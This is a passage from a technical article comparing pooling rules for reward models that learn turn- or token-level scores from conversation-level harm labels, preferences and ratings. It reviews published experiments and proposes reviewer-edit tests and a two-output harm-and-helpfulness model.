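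Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 existing ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In their test, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and the reward model picked one. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those produced using a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the gap generally widened with more candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn benchmark, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, largely because accuracy on reasoning rose from 78.6% to 82.5%.

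The results support training on differences in earlier turns, but the same language model generated the pairs, played the user in the test and judged the outcome. The comparison model also received no extra data, so some of the gain could come from having 31,000 more examples, regardless of their content.

The reward model gives one score to the whole conversation, so the experiment didn't compare pooling rules. But the pairs would suit sum or mean pooling, because every new reply in the rejected version is deliberately poor, and max pooling would correct only the worst of them. For harm labels, a developer could adapt the method to spoil one randomly chosen reply, then check whether the model identifies that turn as the witness.

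### Pooling rules compared on preferences over text

*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several pooling rules under a preference loss, using tokens rather than turns as instances. A model gives each token a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, a pooling rule combines the rewards, and training fits the combined rewards to a ranking of several texts. When there are two texts and the pooling rule is a sum, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss above.

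The sum favours long texts, just as it favours long conversations. One alternative is to multiply the average by the mean length of the texts being compared, which solves the problem of small differences described above.

The other two rules are a soft maximum and a soft minimum. Apart from the same length factor, the soft maximum of a text with $T$ tokens is

$$\beta\ln\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{r_t/\beta},$$

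and the soft minimum replaces $\beta$ with $-\beta$. The learned rewards then guided the training of a language model on two tasks. One was to write five-token prompts that help another model classify text, scored by classification accuracy. The other was to summarise news articles, scored here by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Rule | Prompts, SST-2 | Prompts, Yelp | Prompts, AG News | Summaries, CNN/DailyMail | Summaries, XSum |
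|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 38.17 | 26.33 |
| Sum | same as average | same as average | same as average | 37.93 | 25.90 |
| Soft minimum | 91.9 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 38.01 | 26.30 |
| Soft maximum | 91.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 37.26 | 25.58 |

The soft maximum did best on two of the three prompt datasets and worst on both summary datasets. Yang and colleagues explain that one key word, such as "Category", can make a prompt work, but a good summary needs more than a few key words. The difference between these tasks resembles that between a conversation with one decisive reply and one that users judge as a whole.

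The evidence for that explanation is weak. The differences on prompts are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences on summaries are larger than that variation, but if the code follows the formula, the experiment on summaries mostly compares different treatments of length. Yang and colleagues set $\beta=2$, so a token with a reward of 1 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a token with a reward of 0, which is close to averaging. Doubling a text's length adds $2\ln 2=1.39$ to the soft maximum, more than raising every token's reward from 0 to 1 would add. It lowers the soft minimum by the same amount.

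The rewards also came from automatic quality measures, not human preferences, and nobody checked the token rewards themselves. When Yang and colleagues varied the soft minimum's $\beta$ from 0.25 to 4, the average ROUGE score on CNN/DailyMail stayed between 32.47 and 32.51. Summary quality is evidently not a sensitive test of how a rule distributes reward.

Later work uses larger instances. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) reward short stretches of text that are complete in meaning. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) score each sentence by how much a prefix score changes from the start of the sentence to its end.

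Qiu and colleagues show that this definition rules out equal weights. With equal weights, the changes would add up to the score of the whole response minus the score of the prompt. The prompt's score cancels when two responses are compared, and the intermediate scores would go untrained, as in the return-only LSTM. They therefore learn attention weights for the sentences. Their model was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench than a model that scores whole responses.

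Another experiment compared pooling rules by training an assistant with each reward model and testing its answers against those of an assistant trained on whole-response rewards. The assistant won 57.6% of comparisons when the reward model used a plain average of the prefix scores, and 54.9% when it used attention-weighted differences. Corrected for answer length, the win rates were 49.8% and 52.2%. With 805 test prompts, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

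The closest comparison on dialogue is *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models on pairs of spoken conversations. In most pairs, one version was a real recording and the other was synthetic speech with the same words. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Pooling of the network's internal vectors | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
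|---|---|---|
| Last position only | 61.6% | 50.1% |
| Attention | 88.8% | 68.4% |
| Mean | 89.1% | 96.7% |

Synthetic speech sounds synthetic throughout, so the mean should do well here. The larger model did worse than the smaller one with two of the three rules, which suggests that training was unstable. The model also pools embeddings instead of scores, so the experiment provides no evidence about turn scores.

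### Edits that separate the rules

Before training anything, a developer can test the assumption behind a pooling rule by editing some conversations, having reviewers label the original and edited versions, and checking whether the labels change as the rule predicts. The table uses the formulas alone to predict the changes for Conversation A, whose five replies have badness scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05.

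| Edit | Max | Mean | Sum | Noisy-OR | Softmax, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Insert a neutral reply (badness 0) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Repeat the harmful reply | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Add twenty ordinary replies (badness 0.05 each) | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2.10 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Move the harmful reply to the end | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

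The third edit separates the rules most clearly. Mean and softmax pooling dilute the harm, so they fit if reviewers judge the longer conversation less harmful, while max pooling fits if they judge it equally harmful. Learned attention has no fixed prediction, because the weight of an added reply depends on training. The last edit tests all five rules, since none of them can represent an effect of order.

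Yes-or-no labels are too coarse for most of these tests. If every reviewer already marks Conversation A harmful, repeating the harmful reply can't change the label. Better options are to measure the share of reviewers who mark each version of a borderline conversation harmful, or to ask reviewers which of two versions is worse. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, a limitation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists, so reviewers who see no difference have to guess. Max pooling therefore predicts an even split for all four edits. With 200 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a split of 60 to 40 would be good evidence against max pooling.

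The edits can go wrong in several ways:

- **The neutral reply may not be neutral.** A goodbye at the end can raise a rating by itself, as the Tartan study suggests, so the extra reply should go in the middle.
- **A repeated reply adds little new harm.** Repeating the same dangerous dose word for word tests how reviewers treat duplicates. Testing whether separate harms add up requires a second harmful reply about something else.
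- **Reviewers may overlook the harmful reply in a long conversation.** The label then changes because of an oversight, not because the reviewers average. Asking them to mark the worst reply reveals whether they noticed it.

The same edits work for helpfulness ratings, with a poor reply in place of the harmful one.

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, test the trained model instead, using artificial datasets with a planted signal like the green tint on the cancer slides. The signal is an easily recognised but irrelevant instance that appears in every negative bag in the training data but only in positive bags in the test data.

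A max-pooling network had a test AUROC of 1.00, while the pooling layer behind attention-based multiple-instance learning scored 1.00 in training and 0.00 in the test. In a second test, where a bag was positive only if it contained two different concepts, the attention layer scored 1.00 and max pooling scored 0.00. A developer could build a dialogue version of such a test by putting a stock disclaimer in every harmless training conversation and moving it to the harmful ones for testing.

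A model can pass such a test without following the assumption. Label inheritance, which ignores the standard assumption, passed the first test with an AUROC of 0.998. Raff and Holt recommend using the tests only to rule models out.

### Why accuracy on conversation labels leaves the choice open

When two dialogues differ only in the last turn, the scores of the shared turns cancel under sum pooling, so the predicted preference depends only on the two last replies. Replacing the scores of all the shared turns with random numbers would not change the accuracy, even on new pairs of the same kind.

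Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove a similar result for ordinary reward models. A model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on complete texts may give any score to an incomplete one. This is likely to matter because the usual training procedure uses only the output at the final token (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026).

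Rashid and colleagues suggest also training on prefixes, labeling each prefix with the preference for the complete text. Given enough data, the difference between two prefix scores then reflects the probability that one leads to a preferred text over the other. But if two conversations differ only in the last turn, their earlier prefixes are identical, and comparing them produces no gradient. This remedy therefore needs pairs that differ earlier, like those in MUSIC.

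Accuracy on conversation labels can still be used to reject a rule that fits badly, but not to choose between rules that fit about equally well. The audio experiments showed that such rules can differ considerably in how well they locate the responsible instances.

A small set of turn labels can show how well a pooling rule identifies harmful replies. Reviewers could mark every harmful reply in 200 harmful conversations, judging each reply by whether the assistant should have given it at that point. The developer can then check how often the highest-scoring turn is one that the reviewers marked. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large difference between two rules. The labels also show whether a model misses a second, milder harm or keeps penalising replies after the harmful one. Tuning a softmax temperature also requires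 turn labels, preferably from conversations not used in the final test.

Developers can also use turn labels to test the pooling assumption without a reward model. If one group of reviewers scores each turn and another labels the whole conversation, the developer can calculate the maximum, mean and noisy-OR of the turn scores and see which best predicts the conversation labels. This avoids the main difficulty in the couples' therapy studies, where a poor fit could come from either the pooling rule or the model that scored the turns.

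### Separate outputs for harm and helpfulness

If reviewers treat harm and helpfulness differently, one model can have two outputs for each turn. Let $b_t$ be the probability that turn $t$ is harmful and $q_t$ its helpfulness. Quality no longer has to equal $1-b_t$, because a reply can be both helpful to the user and harmful. With max pooling for a harm label $y$ and mean pooling for a helpfulness rating $r$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

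$$L=-y\ln\bigl(\max_t b_t\bigr)-(1-y)\ln\bigl(1-\max_t b_t\bigr)+\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_t q_t-r\Bigr)^2 .$$

Suppose a reviewer marks Conversation A harmful, but the user, who got the advice he wanted, gives it four stars, or 0.75. The last row of the table combines the two outputs into a reward, $q_t-2b_t$, which is negative whenever a reply's badness is above 0.5.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Pooled |
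|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badness | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 (max) |
| Helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 (mean) |
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | not pooled |

As before, the harm label corrects only the third reply's badness score. The rating's gradient on each helpfulness score is only 0.012, because the predicted rating is almost right. The model fits both the harm label and the rating, and only the harmful reply gets a negative reward.

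Suppose the only label is an overall rating, and a reviewer gives the conversation two stars, or 0.25, because of the harmful advice. If the model has a single quality output that starts at the helpfulness scores in the table, mean pooling gives all five replies a gradient of 0.21, so the scores of the four harmless replies fall as much as the harmful one's. Min pooling does worse because it lowers the score of the first or fifth reply, both at 0.7, and leaves the harmful third reply at 0.9.

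A harmless but dull conversation might also get two stars, and you can't tell the reason from the label, just as you can't with a thumbs-down. The model may eventually learn to distinguish the two cases from which replies tend to get low ratings across many conversations, but two labels would have distinguished them immediately.

Overall preferences have the same problem, and they also depend on how each reviewer weighs harm against helpfulness. Compare Conversation A with one in which the assistant refuses the harmful request, with a pooled helpfulness of 0.5 and a badness of 0.05. If a reviewer subtracts $w$ times the badness from the helpfulness, A wins when

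$$0.78-0.80w>0.50-0.05w,$$

that is, when $w$ is below about 0.37. Reviewers on either side of that value would choose differently, even if they agreed completely about how harmful and how helpful both conversations were. A model trained on their choices would learn a mixture of their weights.

Asking reviewers two questions takes more of their time, but not every conversation needs both answers, since the developer can omit the loss term for a missing label. The two outputs can share most of the network. Lu and colleagues instead use a single output for both of their criteria, with an instruction that names the criterion to judge. That design could also work for harm and helpfulness if each instruction selects its own pooling rule.
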